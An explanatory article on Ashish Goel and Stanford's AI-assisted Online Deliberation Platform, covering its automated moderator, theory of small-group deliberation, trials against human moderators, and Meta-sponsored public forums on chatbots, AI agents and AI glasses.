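# Ashish Goel and AI-assisted deliberation as a public voice on how AI systems behave

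## From in-person polling to an automated moderator, 2018 to 2020

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a website for group video discussion. It sorts people into rooms of roughly eight to fifteen, shows them a proposal with arguments for and against, and runs the conversation without a human moderator. Two Stanford groups began building it in 2018. One was the Crowdsourced Democracy Team, which the computer scientist Ashish Goel leads. The other was the Center for Deliberative Democracy (later the Deliberative Democracy Lab), where the political scientist James Fishkin was director and Alice Siu associate director. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), three of the platform's builders, report in the book chapter *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that more than 30,000 people had taken part in discussions on it by December 2025. The subjects have included Chile's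 constitution, solar power in Tokyo and, increasingly, AI.

Goel is a professor of Management Science and Engineering at Stanford and chairs the department. His background is in algorithms, and his earlier work dealt with networks, search, advertising and molecular self-assembly. He explains why he changed subjects in *Why social choice*, an undated note on Stanford's website. He counts the failure of major democracies to deliberate and decide well among the world's biggest problems, and since industry has little presence in the area, he thinks academics should build and deploy systems there as well as do theory. His team had already helped 20 American cities run participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, according to Stanford Engineering's *How algorithms can be used to give more voice to the people*.

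### Deliberative Polling and its costs

Deliberation here means structured discussion in which people weigh arguments for and against proposals before giving a view. A mini-public is a small group that organisers choose to resemble a population and convene to consider an issue on its behalf. Fishkin devised his version, Deliberative Polling, in 1988 to address a weakness of ordinary polls. Most people have little reason to study a policy question, a condition social scientists call "rational ignorance", so an ordinary poll mostly records their impressions of headlines and sound bites.

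The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes a method that starts with a poll of a random, representative sample. Organisers then invite members of that sample to spend a weekend in one place and send them balanced briefing materials. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, and each group drafts questions for a panel of competing experts and politicians. At the end, participants answer the original poll again. In Poznań in 2009, for example, participants discussed what to do with a football stadium after the European championship, and the share who wanted the city to finance it fell from 27 to 7 percent.

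The center takes such changes to show what the wider public would conclude if it had the same chance to learn and talk. That is a strong inference, because the changes could also come from the week's news or from answering the same survey twice, so organisers typically compare participants with a control group that does not take part.

In-person deliberation is expensive. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 526 registered voters to a resort outside Dallas for America in One Room. Helena, a nonpartisan group, raised about $3 million to fly them in, or some $5,700 each, and staff of the research institution NORC phoned some of the invited voters three or four times to persuade them to come, as The New York Times reported in *These 526 Voters Represent All of America*. One participant, writing in the Times-Republican (*My time in America in One Room*, 2020), described 40 groups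 of 12 to 15 people, each with its own moderator. To justify the cost, organisers tend to cover several large topics in one weekend and rarely take up a single narrow question.

Holding the meeting by video call removes the need for flights and a hotel, but it still takes 40 moderators. Siu hoped, "in our dreams", that hundreds of thousands of groups could deliberate at once, she said in an interview for *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020). This was a news article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had funded part of the work with a 2018 seed grant. Each group would need a moderator, and Siu thought even thousands would be too hard to train. Moderators in a Deliberative Poll need training because they have to stay neutral on the substance, which does not come naturally to most people running a meeting. According to the article, Fishkin, Siu and Goel saw almost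 at once that they would have to automate the job.

Fishkin had already worked on online Deliberative Polls in the early 2000s, and other researchers have since paired ordinary video-conferencing software with human moderators. Gelauff's team judges that these earlier systems often failed to achieve economies of scale.

Goel told Stanford HAI that he wanted to "take societal decision making into the digital age in a positive way". A human moderator, he said, can read body language, knows in advance which topics will be sensitive and senses the undercurrents in a room, and a program does none of this well. The program's advantage is that it can deal with everybody at once. A human moderator can't keep pulling people aside to ask whether a remark offended them, but with each person at a separate screen, Goel said, "we can give a targeted prompt to each individual".

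In the first version, staff had to assign participants to groups one by one, and the system could host only two or three groups at a time, the developers Lodewijk Gelauff and Sukolsak Sakshuwong recalled in the Brown Institute's *2020-21 Magic Grant Profile*. After classroom pilots, the first deliberation with more than 100 people took place in April 2020, when 157 participants in Japan discussed solar power in Tokyo. By then the pandemic had stopped most in-person meetings, and Gelauff thought it had raised interest in the project. Within about a year, the system could host 50 groups at once.

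### One session, step by step

Gelauff and colleagues describe a session on the platform as it stood in 2026, some parts of which were added after 2020. Before the session begins, participants in a Deliberative Poll answer the first survey and receive the briefing materials.

Participants open a link in a web browser a few minutes before the start, and the software fills one room after another by drawing at random from those who have arrived. Organisers used to send each person a link to a particular room, but they could not predict who would turn up, and rooms came out lopsided. The team added random assignment on arrival in March 2021, which mostly fixed that. It also means that latecomers tend to land together in the last rooms to fill, so those rooms are not quite random samples of the participants.

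The room opens with an optional welcome video and a series of instructions. Participants then introduce themselves, which also lets them practice using the speaking button.

**The speaking queue.** Everyone starts with a muted microphone and a small video image. Clicking "Request to Speak" gives a participant the floor if it is free; the microphone opens, the image grows and a timer counts down from 45 seconds. If someone else is talking, the participant joins a queue that the whole room can see. An interrupt button pauses the speaker's timer and allows 15 seconds of simultaneous speech, mostly for sound problems or a quick clarification. The team also tried a weighted queue, which shared speaking time slightly more equally, but after early tests it chose a queue that people could see and understand.

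A typical agenda has three to six items, usually proposals. A recorded voice introduces each item, sometimes after a short video, and a panel beside the video shows arguments for and against it that the organisers have vetted. There is no text chat because early users found it distracting.

Any participant can propose moving to the next item. The software then polls the room privately, and the proposal passes if at least two people and more than half of those who respond vote in favour. Because only responses count, two participants in a room of twelve could in principle close a topic if no more than one other person responded. In October 2024 the team added an optional experimental setting that requires larger majorities early in the discussion of an item.

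The vote is backed by a time budget, which the software recalculates at the start of every item. It sets aside 15 of the minutes left in the session for drafting questions and divides the rest among the remaining items in proportion to the lengths the organiser gave them. Suppose that leaves 40 minutes for four items of equal length. The first gets 10 minutes, and if the group finishes it in 4, the other three get 12 each. Prompts appear at 90 and 100 percent of an item's allotted time, and at 120 percent the group moves on regardless. In this example, the first item would end after 12 minutes at the latest, leaving a little over 9 for each of the others. The last item ends at 100 percent. People already in the queue always get to speak before the item ends.

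A nudge is a private on-screen prompt that invites a quiet participant to speak. It normally appears after a participant has been silent for three minutes. If nobody has spoken for 20 seconds, everyone in the room gets one. A supervisor can also send one by hand. The software picks the wording at random from up to 20 prepared texts, some of which quote an argument the group has neglected. It also skips some nudges at random, which gives the team a baseline for measuring whether they work.

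According to the software's change log, which Gelauff's team published with the chapter, the platform logged nudges as shown from February 2025 to February 2026 when participants never saw them. Stanford convened the Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents with several technology companies during that period, in November 2025, so any account that credits nudges with drawing out quiet participants at the forum is wrong.

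In the last 15 minutes, each participant may write one question for the experts. Participants rank the questions, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it. Starting with the top-ranked question, the group suggests improvements and the question's author edits the text. The group then ranks the questions again to pick one. It picks the second in a separate ranking, which is meant to prevent two near-identical questions from both being chosen.

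Participants leave their rooms for a plenary session on an ordinary video service, where experts answer questions from all the groups. Longer events repeat this cycle for other topics. At the end, participants take the survey again, and the organisers compare the two sets of answers. Groups do not have to agree on anything at any stage.

A few administrators and helpers supervise every room from a dashboard, and helpdesk staff answer technical questions. An administrator can listen in unseen, message a participant, silence or remove someone, and force a room to move to the next item. A handful of staff can cover dozens of rooms, far fewer than if each room had a trained moderator.

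### Which parts are AI

Stanford HAI's headline called the system a "Moderator ChatBot", while the lab describes the platform as "AI-assisted" on the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Our Team* page. "AI-assisted" is more accurate, because the automated moderator consists mostly of timers, fixed rules and group votes. Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues (2023) preferred "self-moderating" in *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators*. Participants hear a recorded voice and cannot converse with it.

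During a live session, language processing turns speech into text and scores that text for toxicity, meaning the likelihood that a remark is abusive, and for relevance to the topic. Since May 2022 it has also tracked which of the prepared arguments the group has discussed, so that a nudge can mention the one that has come up least. The queue, the clock, the votes and the ranking of questions would work the same without language processing, but the room would lose its subtitles, automatic abuse warnings and more specific nudges. In 2020 the team was also experimenting with software to detect whether a speaker was angry, but Gelauff and colleagues do not include this in their 2026 list of the uses of AI.

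AI plays a larger part after the rooms close. Since April 2025, organisers have been able to run a tool that groups similar questions from all the rooms and produces a short list for the experts within minutes. Organisers choose whether the list contains participants' own questions or new ones that a language model writes to represent each group. With the second option, machine-written text comes closest to standing in for the participants' own words.

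The software has no persona, and it does not summarise the discussion, take a position or look for consensus. By 2026 this was clearly a design choice, since other researchers had shown that language models can steer a discussion or stand in for its participants.

Much of the restraint comes from Fishkin's rules for human moderators, which bar them from expressing opinions, adding information, correcting false statements, taking a show of hands or pushing for agreement. A summary would break several of these rules, because whoever summarises decides what mattered. Gelauff and colleagues also want groups to run their own conversation and talk to one another, and a moderator with a personality would lead participants to defer to it. A poor analysis of a transcript can be rerun, but they are wary of letting AI affect a live discussion in ways nobody can undo, so most AI interventions during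 a session need a person's approval.

Because the software is neutral, it does not correct false statements, so any correction has to come from another participant, the prepared arguments or the expert panel. Its neutrality also gives whoever writes the agenda a lot of influence. The organiser chooses the proposals, the arguments on each side, their order, and which of them appear by default and which only after a click. The nudges draw on the same list, so the software will not promote an argument that is missing from it, however good. The software had no option to shuffle the arguments until May 2025, and the shuffling was uneven until January 2026. A neutral moderator therefore gives some protection against a biased discussion but none against a biased agenda, which matters more when the sponsor has an interest in the answer.

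The designers have most clearly changed their minds about how much to automate in their handling of abuse. In the 2020 account, if a remark's toxicity score passed a set threshold, the software asked the people who were not speaking whether it was offensive. If a majority said yes, the speaker lost the floor for a few minutes, without staff involvement. By 2026, a high score, a match on a list of banned words or a participant's complaint of abuse still led to a poll of the others in the room, but a human supervisor now received the result and decided what to do. According to the change log, the team redesigned the vote in January 2023 and added automatic escalation of high scores in October 2023. Gelauff and colleagues do not say what prompted the change, though it fits their rule about keeping a person in charge of interventions. It also removes the risk that a majority could silence an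 unpopular speaker whom the software had wrongly flagged. The toxicity scores came from Perspective, a tool by Google and its sister company Jigsaw, until May 2026, when the team replaced it with a service it hosts itself.

### What the designers think is lost online

Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that an online meeting is sometimes the wrong choice. Their first reason is that people make friends between sessions, over coffee and shared meals, and the team has not managed to reproduce that on a screen. Reporters from The New York Times had the same worry about copying the Dallas weekend, where they watched a 24-year-old cashier from Michigan become close to three men in their seventies over several meals. A microbiologist from Nebraska insisted on the first full day that nothing had changed his mind, but by the end of dinner on the last night he favoured a public health insurance option.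 He credited his group's arguments, and one case is thin evidence that meals change opinions. Still, part of a Deliberative Poll's effect may come from time spent without a moderator of any kind.

The second loss is attendance, because an invitation that takes no travel is easy to accept but also easy to drop. According to the chapter's figures, the 157 people in the Japanese deliberation of April 2020 spent 256 hours in the rooms, or 58 percent of the 440 hours scheduled (about 2.8 hours each). The share for Chile's constitutional deliberation in March 2021 was 64 percent. These are not dropout rates, since late arrivals and rooms that finished early account for some of the gap, but someone who has flown to Texas to deliberate in person is much less likely to miss the second session.

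Meeting online also affects who can take part. Carers and people with health or mobility problems may find it much easier to join from home. Others lack the computer skills, have an impairment that the interface accommodates poorly, or live somewhere without a fast connection or a quiet room. Their opinions may well differ from those of people who log on without trouble, which is a problem for a method that depends on a representative sample. The team suggests training, clear instructions and stipends that participants could spend on internet access, childcare or renting a room for the day.

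## Theory and trials of small groups without a human moderator, 2016 to 2026

An automated moderator makes it cheap to run many small groups, but together they may not produce a good decision for a large public. Goel was working on this problem before the platform existed. In *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, Goel and Lee (2016) model each person's opinion as a point on a map of possible opinions and assume that people prefer points closer to their own. The goal is to find the point with the smallest total distance from everyone's opinions, which on a line is the median.

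In the procedure Goel and Lee studied, everyone starts with one vote. Three people meet, agree on someone to represent them and give that person their votes, and the process repeats with new groups until one person holds every vote. Suppose three people want to spend $2 million, $3 million and $10 million on a park. The first and third would each rather be represented by the second than by each other, so the second wins and the $10 million person has little influence. Goel and Lee proved that when the options lie on a line, grid, tree or similar map, the result is very close to the median of the whole public, even if people act strategically. The number of meetings per person grows only with the square of the logarithm of the population. They also proved that, under some natural conditions, meetings of two can't do the same, because a pair that treats both members fairly has no protection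 against an extremist.

Fain, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice*, found a partial way around this. Random pairs bargain one after another, and if a pair can't agree, the previous pair's result stands. The two bargainers end up at the median of their own ideal points and this fallback, so the fallback has the same effect as a third person's ideal point. On the same kinds of map, the expected total distance settles at no more than 1.208 times the minimum, and nine rounds with at most 20 people are enough to get below 1.22. On maps of any shape, the guarantee weakens to 3 times the minimum. The method is attractive because pairs can invent options nobody had put on a ballot, such as a mix of gym equipment, a remodeled dining hall and scholarship money instead of one new building.

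### Metric distortion

These multiples are values of metric distortion, which measures how many times greater voters' total distance from a voting rule's choice can be than their total distance from the best option. The rule uses only voters' rankings of the options, not the distances, and distortion is the worst case over all distances that fit those rankings.

Suppose options A and B lie 2 apart. Half the voters stand midway between them and lean very slightly to A, and the other half stand exactly at B. The vote ties. If A is chosen, half the voters are at distance 1 and half at distance 2, an average of 1.5. If B is chosen, the distances are 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The average distance is therefore three times as large under A, but the ballots don't show this. A rule that breaks ties in favour of B fails just as badly in the mirror image, where half the voters stand at A and the other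 half lean very slightly to B.

This is why no deterministic rule, one that always picks the same winner from the same ballots, can have a distortion below 3. Tossing a coin would reduce the expected total distance between voters and the winner in this example to twice the minimum, but harder examples show that no randomised rule can have a distortion below 2.11.

Now suppose random groups of three discuss A and B, and each group picks the option with the smaller total distance from its members. A group chooses A only if all three members come from the middle, which happens one time in eight. The other seven times it chooses B, because at least one member stands at B and would lose a lot under A, while members from the middle would lose little under B. The discussion brings out how much people care, which a ranking leaves out.

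Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025), in *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, turned this intuition into general bounds. Many random groups compare each pair of options. An option beats another if it wins in more than half of the groups, and the option that beats the most others is chosen (the Copeland rule). In their averaging model, a group always picks the option with the smaller total distance, as in the example. In their random choice model, a group picks each option with a probability proportional to its supporters' total strength of preference. If A's supporters in a group have a total strength of 1 and B's have 2, the group picks B two times in three.

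| Model | Groups of 2 | Groups of 3 | Groups of 4 | Floor without deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4.41 | 2.78 | – | 3 (deterministic rules) |
| Random choice | 3.35 | 2.31 | 1.91 | 2.11 (randomised rules) |

The figures for groups are upper bounds, so the true worst case may be lower. Groups of three in the averaging model and groups of four in the random choice model guarantee better results than voting alone can, and as groups grow the bound approaches 1, a perfect choice. Pairs do poorly here too, though *Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) later lowered their bound to 3 by pairing voters who disagree and also counting individual votes.

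The result depends on groups comparing given pairs of options. Goel and colleagues show why with a case where one compromise is at a distance of just over 1 from everybody, while every possible group also has an option of its own, at distance 1 from its members and 3 from everyone else. If groups name their favourite, each names its own option. Whatever rule then combines the answers, the winner's total distance from everybody is almost three times the compromise's, and making the groups somewhat larger doesn't help. If random groups instead compare the compromise with one particular group's option, nearly all of them choose the compromise. A full ranking of the options from each group would also work.

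### How well the theory fits a Deliberative Poll

Every room on the platform discusses the same predetermined proposals, which is roughly what the theorems require. But Deliberative Polling polls people individually instead of asking each room to choose between the proposals, so there are no group decisions for a Copeland rule to count.

The random choice model narrows this gap. Goel and colleagues note that it can also describe people changing their minds. In this reading, each member switches sides with a probability equal to the other side's share of the group's total strength of preference, and then a randomly drawn member decides. If people behaved this way, a poll of individuals after the discussion would produce, on average, the same shares as the groups' joint choices, and the guarantee would also apply to the poll.

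That condition is demanding, because it requires the people with the most at stake to be the most persuasive. In a real group, the most persuasive people could be the most confident or the best educated. Goel and colleagues calculated that the bounds get worse as opinion change depends less on strength of preference, and move towards those for letting one random voter decide.

These models differ more fundamentally from Fishkin's method over the purpose of discussion. In the models, people already know what they want, and talking reveals how strongly they want it. Munagala and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences stay the same during deliberation. Fishkin developed his method because he thinks most people have not yet formed a considered view. Goel and Lee conceded in 2016 that if beliefs change, one would want the median of the new opinions.

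Participants on the platform do change their opinions, but not all in the same way. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), including Goel, studied two polls run with Meta, with 6,342 and 1,529 people. They compared how participants ranked relative to one another on each question before and after the deliberation. The order changed more among people who deliberated than among those who only took the surveys, so discussion had changed who agreed with whom.

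Group size is a smaller worry. Goel and colleagues justify very small groups partly by citing research suggesting that conformity sets in at about five people and that conversation gets worse above eight. The platform's designers recommend groups of 8 to 15, but no-shows bring rooms down to about eight. The 1,368 English-language rooms in the team's study of nudges averaged 7.7 people.

I think the theory gives reason to expect that small groups can be enough, but it doesn't guarantee anything about any poll the platform has hosted.

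### Trials against human moderators

Nobody can measure voters' true distances from a policy, so the trials test only whether people on the platform end up with about the same views as they would have with a human moderator.

The 2023 parity study by Gelauff and colleagues compared the online Japanese deliberation on solar power with an earlier in-person one on a very similar topic. Participants were about as satisfied online, and the team judged the platform to be on a par with the in-person event. The team also found preliminary evidence that men and women took part more equally online. The comparison is weak evidence because the two events had different participants and took place at different times, and because the team had built the platform it was evaluating.

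A Finnish trial in November 2023 was much stronger. Herne and Grönlund report in *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?* that organisers drew a stratified random sample of 30,000 Finns, of whom 671 took part. The organisers randomly assigned participants to meet in person with human moderators, on Zoom with human moderators, or on Stanford's platform with automated moderation. Groups had about ten members, and everyone got the same briefing materials and could question experts.

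The participants discussed two citizens' initiatives on drugs and two on fuel prices. Lovio reports in *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that support for legalising cannabis rose and support for lifting the excise duty on diesel fell, regardless of how people had met. Herne and Grönlund found that people learned and became less polarised in all three settings, though how far opinions moved differed slightly. Herne also said the automated version was considerably cheaper.

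Reul and colleagues ran a randomised comparison in Nepal in May 2025, where 268 people used the platform to discuss agricultural policy. Connection problems were worse there, so the rooms were audio-only, and the final stage of the session also differed. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings "mostly hold", a phrase that does not specify the exceptions. In Britain, Nesta, an innovation foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to online or in-person workshops in 2025 and found no evidence that meeting in person was better. The workshops had human facilitators, so the result supports meeting online but is not evidence for automating facilitation.

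In the Finnish trial, replacing the moderator did not change the outcome much. But all three groups read the same materials and heard from experts, so their opinions might have moved together even if the small-group discussions had contributed little. More participants would not resolve this. To measure the effect of the discussions, researchers would need a group that read the materials and heard from the experts but had no discussion.

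### Nudges, ratings and merged questions

The nudge is the best-measured part of the automated moderator because the software has randomly skipped some nudges since 2022, typically 15 percent. Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, analysed 27,899 nudges that participants received and 5,222 that the software skipped, all before the logging fault of 2025. Within 30 seconds, 10.4 percent of nudged participants asked to speak, compared with 6.4 percent when the software skipped the nudge.

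That is a relative increase of almost two-thirds, but it amounts to one extra request for every 25 nudges. The first nudge works best, at around 15 percent, and the effect is gone by the fourth. A 30-second window also can't show whether a nudge led someone to make a remark they would never have made or just to make it sooner.

The team had GPT-4 rate the quality of remarks from 1 to 5 on justification, novelty, how far they built on earlier remarks and how much they gave others to discuss. Remarks after a nudge scored no lower than remarks after a skipped nudge. Among 607 people who had spoken both with and without a nudge, the average difference in scores was close to zero.

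The team checked GPT-4's ratings in a small test, in which eight research assistants scored 30 statements from a 2021 event. The team compared each score with the average of the other raters' scores. GPT-4 came closer to that average than a single person did, but groups of three people came closer still on all four criteria. The assistants agreed only weakly with one another about novelty. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the test matters today mainly because the finding about nudged remarks depends on it.

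Researchers have since used language models for a task closer to Goel's theory, merging the questions that rooms send to the experts. Each room sends two, so 60 rooms produce 120, far more than a panel can answer. According to Gelauff and colleagues' 2026 chapter, De and colleagues (2026) demonstrated how to merge them quickly into a representative list of "superquestions". Questions are the only thing a room chooses jointly, and each room writes its own, much like the groups with pet options in Goel's example. Merging them can reveal a concern that many rooms share, even if every room words it differently.

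### The scale reached so far

The platform is still far from the hundreds of thousands of simultaneous groups that Siu hoped for in 2020. Its largest event so far, in December 2022, had 7,863 participants from 32 countries, speaking 19 languages, in 890 rooms over four sessions. Even 100,000 groups would be more than a hundred times as many. The platform had over 30,000 participants in total between 2018 and 2025, enough to fill only a few thousand rooms of ten.

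Gelauff and colleagues list 54 events with at least 100 participants, and the median event had about 265. They say a traditional in-person Deliberative Poll has 200 to 300. Automation has so far allowed many more events of this size, but only occasionally much larger ones.

Polling doesn't need many participants, since a good random sample of a few hundred can represent a country. Larger numbers matter if the aim is to have the public at large deliberate instead of a sample. In 2004, Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman proposed a national "Deliberation Day" before elections. Gelauff and colleagues think online rooms could make something like it affordable, but say that the benefits would need testing at that scale and that getting people to turn up would still be hard.

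### AI that does more than moderate

Other researchers have given AI a much larger role than Goel's team has. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Participants in groups of four or five give a language model their opinions, and it drafts four candidate statements of their common ground. The model then revises the group's statement in response to criticism. According to Sharoff's summary of the results in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 people in Britain preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and their views converged. Views also tended to move towards the majority's position, even though the revised statements mentioned minority objections.

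Only one part of the study, a virtual citizens' assembly in April and May 2023, used a demographically representative sample, according to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026). The assembly had no expert testimony. The Habermas Machine produces a joint answer, which Goel's theorems require and Deliberative Polling avoids. The drift towards the majority is the kind of pressure Fishkin's rules are meant to prevent.

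AI can also help people prepare for a discussion without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 Americans in 391 text-chat groups of three. Before discussing a policy, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a control group watched an unrelated video.

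Groups that had talked to the chatbot then had better discussions, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and 0.27 compared with writing alone. About 62 percent of them scored above the median video group. The gain appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start. Most differences in attitude, such as a better understanding of the other side, faded after the discussions. Opinions changed by about the same amount in all three conditions, but for people who had used the chatbot, more of the change came before the discussion.

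The same language model, Gemma 4, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so it may have favoured the style of argument it encourages. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and had people review 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The discussions also took place between three paid volunteers typing to each other, so the results may not apply to eight people talking on video.

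Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested whether people would accept AI in these roles. They showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as summarising, fact-checking and moderating, and randomly varied whether a person or an AI did the work. People were less willing to join a deliberation when AI did these tasks, and expected the discussion to be worse. The effect was stronger among those who saw AI as risky.

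These were reactions to a description, and people who take part may respond more favorably. Grönlund said almost all the Finnish participants, including those with the automated moderator, considered the event a success. But they had already agreed to come. If the mention of AI puts off the people who worry about it most, a poll loses part of its sample before the first session, and that loss would do the most damage when the poll is about AI.

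## Asking the public about AI on the platform, 2022 to 2026

The platform came to be used for technology policy through Meta. In 2022 the company asked about 250 people in five countries what it should do about misleading posts on climate change, in a pilot it ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. Participants heard from experts, then voted on policies that Meta had drawn up. Platformer reported in *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* that Meta would not disclose what they had chosen, but said that the groups had reached a similar consensus.

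Meta moved to Stanford's platform in December 2022, when people in 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality and how responsible the owners of virtual spaces should be for preventing it. Meta uses the name "Community Forums" for the Deliberative Polls it sponsors. It lists four more since then, including one it shared with five other companies.

| Date | Subject | Countries | People |
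|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Harassment in virtual reality | 32 countries | 6,488 |
| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents (Industry-Wide Forum) | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | AI glasses and other wearables | India, United States | 580 |

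Published attendance figures often differ, mainly because the platform counts everyone it assigns to a room, while the reports count only people who completed surveys both before and after the discussions. For the 2022 forum, the platform's figure is 7,863 and Meta's is 6,488.

Other organisers have used Deliberative Polling for questions about AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a March 2024 poll in Taiwan on using AI to protect the integrity of information.

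### Chatbots, October 2023

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the chatbot forum in June 2023. In *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI*, he argued that the "values" companies build into their AI models should reflect viewpoints from across society. He said the results "could then help inform our systems".

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how the forum worked. Goel, Fishkin and Siu were among the nine contributors. The polling firm YouGov surveyed about 16,300 people from its online panels, and a third of them said they were interested in taking part. YouGov invited 3,974 of these people to deliberate, and 1,545 did. Another 1,108 formed the control group. Over one weekend, participants in each country discussed 38 proposals in their own language.

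Participants cared a great deal about consent. The share who would let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 7 to 11 percentage points in every country, to between 25 and 38 percent. Support rose to between 78 and 88 percent if the user knew and could see and delete the history.

People also became less keen on constant warnings. Before the discussions, 34 percent of Americans wanted a chatbot to say in every reply that it was a bot, making this the most popular option. Afterwards 19 percent did, while 39 percent preferred a notice at sign-up and 37 percent preferred periodic reminders.

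In each country, only about 37 percent ended up agreeing that users who know what they are dealing with should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romantic relationships, and more than 70 percent wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship.

The results on human-like chatbots need more careful reading. A "human-like" chatbot was one that would write and interact as much like a person as possible. Participants said whether they wanted such chatbots at all, then rated two proposals, one in which the user was not informed and one in which the user was.

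| Percent in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| As human-like as possible, even if the user is not informed | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| As human-like as possible, if the user is informed | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |

Broxmeyer, writing for Meta in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, reported that a majority accepted human-like chatbots as long as people were informed. That was true in all four countries, but the average rating of this proposal rose by a statistically significant amount only in Spain. In Brazil, support rose by almost 11 points, but part of that rise matches a 4-point fall in "don't know" answers, and the average rating hardly moved.

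The American majority of 51.7 percent also depends on who was in the sample. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, about 60 percent of the American participants had used it or a similar chatbot. Support for human-like chatbots was around 20 points higher among these users than among non-users. YouGov weighted the results for age, gender, education and race, but not for chatbot use. If users had made up 40 percent of the sample instead of 60, support would have been up to 4 points lower, and the majority would probably have disappeared.

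The percentages also don't show why people changed their minds. On the general question, Spaniards moved strongly towards human-like chatbots, while the share of Germans against them rose from 37 to 45 percent. A designer could try to fix what worried the Germans, but would first need to know what it was. Chang and colleagues left a deeper analysis of the reasons to later reports.

### Agents and glasses, 2024 and 2025

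The October 2024 forum was about AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants discussed 19 proposals, and another 1,033 people formed the control group, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Goel was not an author of that analysis.

Participants wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers, rather than accept a default or decide only once. They also wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to tell users when they were responding to emotional cues. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users could not see what was happening, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. With those conditions met, they were fairly enthusiastic. They favoured human-like agents that respond to emotion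 and agents tailored to a culture or region, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*.

A year later Stanford convened the Industry-Wide Forum with Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Participants were happy for agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

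Participants again liked culturally adapted agents but added that an agent should ask people about their norms rather than guess from location or language, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*. Siu said more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider agenda.

Meta's forum on wearables took place in the same month and dealt mostly with AI glasses. Participants considered when the glasses should record and who should make the rules. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published separate reports on the 319 American participants (2026) and the 261 Indian participants, who deliberated in Hindi (2026).

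| Percent in favour, before → after | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses decide for themselves what to capture | 18 → 16 | 53 → 39 |
| Glasses choose what to capture but ask permission first | 41 → 46 | 70 → 76 |
| Glasses capture only when the wearer directs them | 73 → 86 | 81 → 81 |
| Individuals decide how to use glasses in public | 59 → 68 | 73 → 71 |
| Governments decide how people use glasses in public | 32 → 39 | 65 → 74 |

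These reports give more of the participants' reasoning. People worried that always-on glasses would record bystanders without their consent and that the wearer's own data might leak. They made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled users, who might need the glasses to interpret their surroundings without asking permission every few seconds. Many American participants doubted their government's motives and competence, while Indian participants tended to see theirs as the proper authority over public places. For workplaces and schools, about 80 percent in both countries wanted the institution to set the rules, partly because students could use the glasses to cheat.

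The lab's evidence for these reasons is less reliable than its figures. Several quotations appear word for word in both reports, although the two countries deliberated separately, so a reader can't tell which country they came from. Both reports also describe the platform as nudging people to speak, but a software fault hid the nudges from participants that month.

The Indian sample is a bigger problem. The lab calls it representative of the general population, but 63 percent of participants lived in cities and 45 percent were graduates, in a country where most people live in rural areas and most adults have no degree. The results are better read as the views of a group that is younger, more urban and more educated than the country as a whole.

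### The case for using forums to govern AI

Siu has made the fullest argument for giving the public this role. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, written after press reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, Siu (2025) says that a small group decides in private how AI systems may behave, and that those decisions affect millions of people. She thinks even well-meaning companies get things wrong because they are competing, moving fast and blind to some problems. Individual users may not follow the technical details, but she argues that a diverse group with time to learn can raise questions that a company's own staff would miss.

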